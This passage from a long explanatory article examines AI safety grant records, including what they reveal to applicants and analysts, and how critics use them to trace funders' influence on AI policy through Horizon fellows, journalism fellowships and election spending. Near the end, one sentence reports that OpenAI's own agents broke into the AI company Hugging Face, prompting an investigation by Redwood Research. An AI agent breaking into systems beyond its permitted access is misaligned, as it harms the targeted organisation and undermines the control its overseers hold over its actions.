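| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | Spain | $212,510 | Website on AI risk scenarios |
| LISA | UK | $739,105 | General support |
| University of Oxford | UK | $264,666 | Protecting AI systems from cyber theft |
| ARENA | UK | $1,037,061 | Training course |

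Canada comes first in this sample with $2.25 million, ahead of the UK with $2.04 million. But the sample is too small to rank countries, since adding LISA's March 2025 grant of $1.65 million would put the UK well ahead. Sorting by currency would be quicker but wouldn't work either, because Open Philanthropy made the Trajectory Labs grant in Canadian dollars and the Mila and Oxford grants in US dollars.

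The recipient's address may also be a poor guide to where the work happens. The Spanish group's website is for policymakers and researchers anywhere. Outside AI, Open Philanthropy gave almost $3 million to the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine for a trial of mosquito nets in Côte d'Ivoire, and a table by address would count all of it as British. The address may be good enough for research, but for policy work an analyst usually wants to know whose policy the grantee is trying to change.

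Even a correct country table would be hard to interpret. A country might receive little Open Philanthropy money because its think tanks prefer local funders, as Todd described. A funder's open call is better evidence of a gap, because it shows that the funder has money for the work and is looking for people to do it. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million in 2026 for work on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million.

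### Reading the records as an applicant

For someone looking for a job, a large recent grant is a good sign, especially if the purpose text mentions expansion. FAR.AI's $28.7 million grant was partly to enlarge its technical research team. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, got $68 million over three years and was roughly tripling its capacity, according to Coefficient Giving. Repeat grants suggest stability, and Open Philanthropy's old records identified them with phrases like "this follows our April 2023 support". But that phrase comes from the Center for AI Safety's exit grant, so it's worth reading the whole paragraph.

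Newcomers can also use the records to find training programmes that funders support, such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and the Horizon fellowship for people going into policy. Coefficient Giving cites MATS's own figure that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.

An applicant can use past grants to decide whom to ask for money and how much to request. The LTFF typically gave $10,000 to $150,000, and Manifund notes that the LTFF's successor now states this range as its policy. BlueDot Impact gives up to $20,000 in its quickest program and takes about five days to decide. Coefficient's grants run from $12,000 to $160 million, which is too wide a range to guide a request, so an applicant needs to find recipients of a similar size doing similar work.

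Grant lists don't show an applicant's odds of being funded. For those, an applicant needs something like the LTFF report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, which covers a period ending in April 2023. The fund paid 327 grants, averaging about $37,000, and accepted 37% of all applications, or 50% excluding those it rejected at first glance. The median wait for an answer was 29 days. The public report omits 52 grantees at their request, so it is missing about one grantee in six.

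Searching by name can miss much more than that. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a course that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy funded it at least six times in two years.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Focus area |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | ARENA | $18,800 | Advanced AI |
| 2023 | Conjecture | $223,569 | Advanced AI |
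| 2023 | AI Safety Support | $146,165 | Advanced AI |
| 2023 | ARENA | $127,350 | Advanced AI |
| July 2024 | ARENA | $318,272 | Capacity building |
| January 2025 | ARENA | $1,037,061 | Capacity building |

Conjecture, an AI company in London, hosted the course, and Open Philanthropy noted in the record that AI Safety Support would receive a second grant for the same program. Someone who searched for ARENA as a recipient would find $146,150 for 2023, or 28% of what the course received that year. Someone who searched for Conjecture might mistake the course grant for support of the company's own research, along with another grant it received to provide London office space for MATS scholars whose program had begun in Berkeley.

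The change of focus area in 2024 is even more misleading. An analyst who followed Barnes's first step and filtered on the AI heading would see ARENA's funding stop after 2023, but Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a single grant twice as large as the whole 2023 total. This is an example of Tan's objection. Searching for "ARENA" in the purpose text instead of the recipient column finds all six grants, but most newer records have no purpose text.

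### Asking what projects need now

Records of past grants don't show whether a recipient still needs money. The public database grantmaking.ai, launched in 2026, tries to collect that information from the projects. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* describes how organizations and individuals post a profile and indicate that they are raising funds, while donors read public comments from experts and others. The plan was for profiles to include how many months of money a project had left and where else it had applied. Projects supply this information and have an obvious reason to make their need sound urgent.

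The site's first grant round offers rare evidence of unmet demand. Manifund reports that 581 applicants competed for $1 million and that 33 received grants, averaging $30,303. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Funding those 58 at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million. Some may have found money elsewhere, and the three reviewers worked quickly and may have made mistakes. Still, a list of past grants could not have produced even this rough estimate.

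The organizers had hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the first round went well. The round closed in July 2026, and in August they wrote that they had many ideas but needed time to settle their plans. As of November 1, they had not announced a second round. Lightcone Commons, a newer platform where several donors fund projects together, imports applications from the site, so a project that applied through the site may still reach other funders.

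## Tracing funders' influence on AI policy

Journalists and critics use grant lists to ask whether a few donors are steering AI policy. Their argument usually has four steps: a funder pays an organization, the organization employs people or places them in government offices, those people work on AI policy, and policy moves toward what the funder wants. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), for example, wrote that wealthy tech donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants, and that this "created a pipeline of talent" into AI labs, academia, think tanks and the federal government.

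Each step needs different evidence, and a grant record is good evidence only for the payment.

| Step | Evidence it needs | What a grant record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Funder pays organization | Grant list or tax filing | Recipient, amount, date |
| Organization places people | Staff lists, biographies | Occasionally names |
| Those people work on the policy | Drafts, emails, testimony, interviews | At most a stated purpose |
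| Policy moves toward the funder's view | A change that would not have happened anyway | Nothing |

The last step is the hardest to show. A senator who takes on an AI fellow, for example, was probably interested in AI already.

### Politico and the Horizon fellows

The best-known investigation of this kind is Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It focuses on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise and places them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such fellows while they work in government. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon.

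Grant records list payments like those in the article. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. It gave $15.5 million to the think tank RAND in April and May 2023, and $97 million in two earlier grants to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

Bordelon relied on Horizon's website, documents and interviews to identify the placements. Three senators who were working on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a license to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

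Bordelon also described ties that no grant list would show. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on its board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Critics in the article feared that focusing on extinction risk would distract Congress from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would protect the leading AI companies from competitors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest in fellows working on issues where their funder had a stake.

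There is less evidence about the fellows' work. Bordelon wrote that they "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills", citing photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI and an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among fellows' tasks. Neither source shows what any fellow wrote.

The evidence about RAND is better. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another policy network and claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff. So someone at a funded organization was clearly promoting a specific policy. The $5.5 million RAND grant for AI work came the same month, but the timing alone doesn't show that the grant led to the proposal. RAND confirmed the email and said its guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. After Alstott and others testified to the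 Senate that autumn, Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests he was already afraid before hearing it.

### The replies

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that Horizon's team had started the fellowship as consultants to the funder, but that even then the funder took no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the program didn't pursue particular policy goals, direct fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Bordelon found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and that the program valued ideological diversity.

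Levine wouldn't say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant. Zwetsloot didn't answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

The congressional offices mostly played down the fellows' roles. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow worked under senior aides and that the senator decided policy. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Offices would probably give answers like these whether or not the fellows had much influence. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, the policy at the center of the article.

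The claims became stronger as other writers repeated them. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote for a Fortune newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", and left out the funded groups' replies. Horizon publishes its fellows' placements on its website, which is hard to reconcile with "covertly". David Skaggs, a former congressman, had made a narrower complaint to Politico that paying fellows through Horizon could mask where the money came from.

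On the EA Forum, one reader accused Politico of a history of bad-faith coverage and of holding criticism to a lower standard than the defense. Another complained that the article dismissed, without giving reasons, Levine's argument that rules for the most advanced models would burden big companies and so help small ones. That complaint is a little unfair, because earlier in the article the AI researcher Deborah Raji had argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime.

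Among the readers who conceded more, one thought it very reasonable to raise the investments, the board seat and the marriage, but guessed, with 70% confidence, that Horizon would look ordinary beside other foundations and companies that work with Congress. For one such comparison, Lazzaro's newsletter reports that five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is about 24 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first fellows.

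### The record of the first fellowship

Open Philanthropy's entry for those fellows is titled "Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)" and lists $2,869,940, dated January 2022. Horizon's name doesn't appear in it, so a search for "Horizon" would miss the grant that started the controversy.

The entry is otherwise unusually informative because it lists all 15 fellows and where they worked. Ten were at think tanks and other nonprofits, three were in federal agencies, and two were in Congress, one in Heinrich's office and one on a Senate Commerce subcommittee. The entry therefore supports two of the six congressional placements Politico described. A researcher needs Horizon's website for the other four.

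It is impossible to tell how much money supported the two fellows in Congress. Splitting the total evenly would give about $191,000 per fellow, or $383,000 for the two. But Open Philanthropy made grants to individual fellows and to some of their hosts, and the total also includes other costs of running the program.

The entry falls under both AI and biosecurity, again without dividing the money between them. Two fellows went to the Center for Health Security and one to the Department of Health and Human Services, so some of the money probably had little to do with AI. An analyst who adds the totals for the two focus areas together will count all $2.87 million twice.

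### Export controls and a senator's bill

In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* applied the same reasoning to export controls on advanced chips, which many people who worry about AI risk support. It reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, which partly fills the gap Levine left. But it presented Good Ventures and its adviser, Open Philanthropy, as separate supporters. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, a forum thread by Muehlhauser, recalled that Good Ventures almost never rejected a recommendation.

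The article also describes $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy as Horizon's seed funding. If this is the 2022 fellowship entry, at least some of the money went directly to fellows and their hosts. Millions more reached Horizon through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds, so the original donors' names are missing.

The Examiner cited Horizon's own profiles to show what the fellows worked on. They described one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls" and another, at the Commerce Department's export control bureau, as researching them. The article also discussed Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of top chips. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but Banks's office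 didn't respond. The article notes that national security hawks also favor export controls, so Banks had other reasons to introduce the bill.

Horizon replied that it does "not take or advance particular policy positions" and that host offices decide what fellows do. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. These placements are decent evidence against party bias, but a funder that wanted stricter AI rules would have good reason to work with both parties. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows were skeptical of effective altruism and of export controls.

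The article reuses Stretton's quotation from Politico word for word, so the two reports are less independent than they look. It also treats the fellows' later government jobs as a sign of lasting influence. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, counts it as a success that every fellow who had finished the program had stayed in policy or public service. It also says it was too early to judge how much the fellowship had changed their careers. Some of them might have gone into government anyway.

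### Money for journalism

In September 2026, another Washington Examiner report, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), linked Anthropic's allies to organizations that warn about AI's possible harms. Being an ally is a much looser tie than a grant. An investor, a former employee and a donor who agrees with the company about regulation could all count as allies, but money from any of them isn't money from Anthropic.

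The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has attracted similar scrutiny. It pays for journalists to spend nine months in newsrooms such as The Guardian, Bloomberg and NBC News. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, traced a "significant part" of Tarbell's funding to Open Philanthropy and so to Moskovitz, whom it called a "left-wing tech billionaire". Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* confirms the connection, listing Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) among 11 funders, along with SFF and the Future of Life Institute. It gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how significant Coefficient's part is.

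Tarbell is open about wanting to affect the debate. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* tells applicants that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" and hold AI companies accountable. That doesn't show that its funders influence individual stories. To test whether they do, a researcher could compare fellows' articles with those of other reporters on the same desk, and ask editors who chose each article's subject.

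Tracing this money may soon get harder. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani 2026, Semafor) reports that Tarbell would spend the $10 million by the end of 2027, partly on grants to newsrooms. Coefficient's list would show a grant to Tarbell but not which newsroom received the money, so a researcher would need Tarbell's own list to find out.

### From single grants to a billion-dollar total

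Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and prominent critic of warnings about AI extinction, cites both individual grants and large totals. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) objected that a documentary presented the campaigner Tristan Harris as a neutral figure. His organization had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk [existential risk] community". The grant's stated purpose is evidence that the funder wanted coordination, which grant descriptions rarely provide.

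The totals are less convincing. In December 2023, Weiss-Blatt estimated that effective altruism organizations had spent half a billion dollars on AI existential risk since 2014, using public data from Open Philanthropy, SFF, the FTX Future Fund and the LTFF. A year later, the estimate was $1.6 billion. About three fifths of the increase was a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute, counted whether or not the institute had spent it. The new estimate also included about $780 million from three Open Philanthropy categories, not all of which was for AI.

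David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, took up this research in November 2025. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), published in Fortune, he blamed "propaganda money" for American distrust of AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show the effect of Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits. The blogger Matthew Adelstein pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses rather than extinction, which isn't what a successful campaign about extinction should produce.

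Members of Congress have also asked for investigations, but mainly into other funders. In July 2026, six House members asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that oppose AI infrastructure (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They cited press coverage and reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, but no grants from the main AI safety funders. Their letter names the businessman Neville Roy Singham, who denies working at the direction of the Chinese Communist Party (The Washington Times, 2026). Leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the FBI about "billionaire-backed activism" against data centers. They relied on a report by Power The Future, an advocacy group, according to Grant County Beat's *PTF report spurs congressional calls for FBI investigation into foreign donors*. Neither letter establishes that anyone broke the law.

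### Agreement, coordination and dependence

Funders often choose people who already agree with them. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy made a 2020 grant for the work of Paul Scharre, a think-tank researcher who "has since advocated for the licensing of advanced AI". The grant may have changed Scharre's mind, or Open Philanthropy may have picked him because his views already pointed that way. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what Scharre thought before 2020, or compare funded people with similar applicants whom the funder turned down. A grant can matter even if it changes nobody's mind, because people who are paid to work on an idea full time will promote it more than people who work on it in their spare time.

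Shared funding doesn't prove coordination either. Weiss-Blatt's map of the field includes hundreds of organizations, and Roytburg notes that they use similar language but don't necessarily share plans. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had already publicly opposed licensing, because it "looks like picking winners", when critics quoted in Politico said it would suit the company. Some activists have no big funder. Weiss-Blatt describes Stop AI, which blockaded OpenAI's offices, as loosely organized volunteers with very little money. However, the "messaging cohesion" grant shows that at least one funder did pay for coordination.

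Funders who publish their grants are also easier to investigate than those who don't. Open Philanthropy's lists gave critics names, dates and amounts, while a donor who gives through a donor-advised fund leaves a much smaller public record. A count of the links journalists have uncovered therefore partly measures how open each funder is.

Critics can reasonably answer some of this by saying that a funder can shape an organization without instructing it. According to Politico, CSET got almost all of its money from Open Philanthropy. CSET replied that it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research, and that some of its researchers emphasized present harms. Even if both claims are true, its staff could still hesitate to start a project that might put the next grant at risk. One EA Forum reader cited a claim by the campaigner Holly Elmore that many effective altruism institutions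 avoided funding public calls for an AI pause because they could lose influence inside AI companies. If so, the effect would mainly be that some organizations never got started. Green-Lowe similarly complains that funders prefer researchers to advocates.

Stan (2026) raises a related concern in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on their share prices. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate how OpenAI's own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The concern about future incentives is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that Redwood softened its investigation. Coefficient Giving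 has called for more funders, partly to build a broader coalition behind AI safety. More funders would also make grantees less dependent on Coefficient.

To measure how much a recipient depends on a funder, an analyst needs the recipient's total income as well as the size of the grant. The $15.5 million for RAND is more than five times the first Horizon entry, but RAND is a large institution with many other clients, so losing the money would threaten it much less.

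### Election money

Grant databases also leave out money for elections, including most of what opponents of stricter AI regulation spend. Much of that money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. "Dark money" is election spending by groups, often nonprofits, that don't disclose where their money came from.

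Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs as of November 6, 2026. Groups that favor stricter rules or campaign against the AI industry's power spent $44.4 million of it, and opponents of stricter regulation spent the other $27.9 million. The biggest donors to the opponents' main network, Leading the Future, were the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, who gave $25 million together. None of the opponents' money would appear in Coefficient Giving's or SFF's lists.

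Election records can also show personal political donations by people connected to the AI companies. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported one such gift, from Dario Amodei, in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit allied with super PACs that support AI safety rules. If such a nonprofit passes money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing may name only the nonprofit.

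Totals vary here too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reported more than $180 million from AI companies and wealthy individuals ahead of the midterms. That is two and a half times Gage's figure, mainly because Campaign Legal Center counts donations instead of spending and includes dark money groups. It also treats OpenAI and Anthropic as parts of one industry lobby, while Gage describes their money as funding opposing sides.

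Gage's figures come from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication that belongs to the Tarbell Center and so shares its funders. The tracker draws on public filings, so anyone who distrusts the figures because of that link can check them.

The effect of the election money is just as hard to show. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Two groups hostile to the AI industry went "11 for 11" against the candidates they targeted, though Husted was on both lists, so they targeted ten people in total. Most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.
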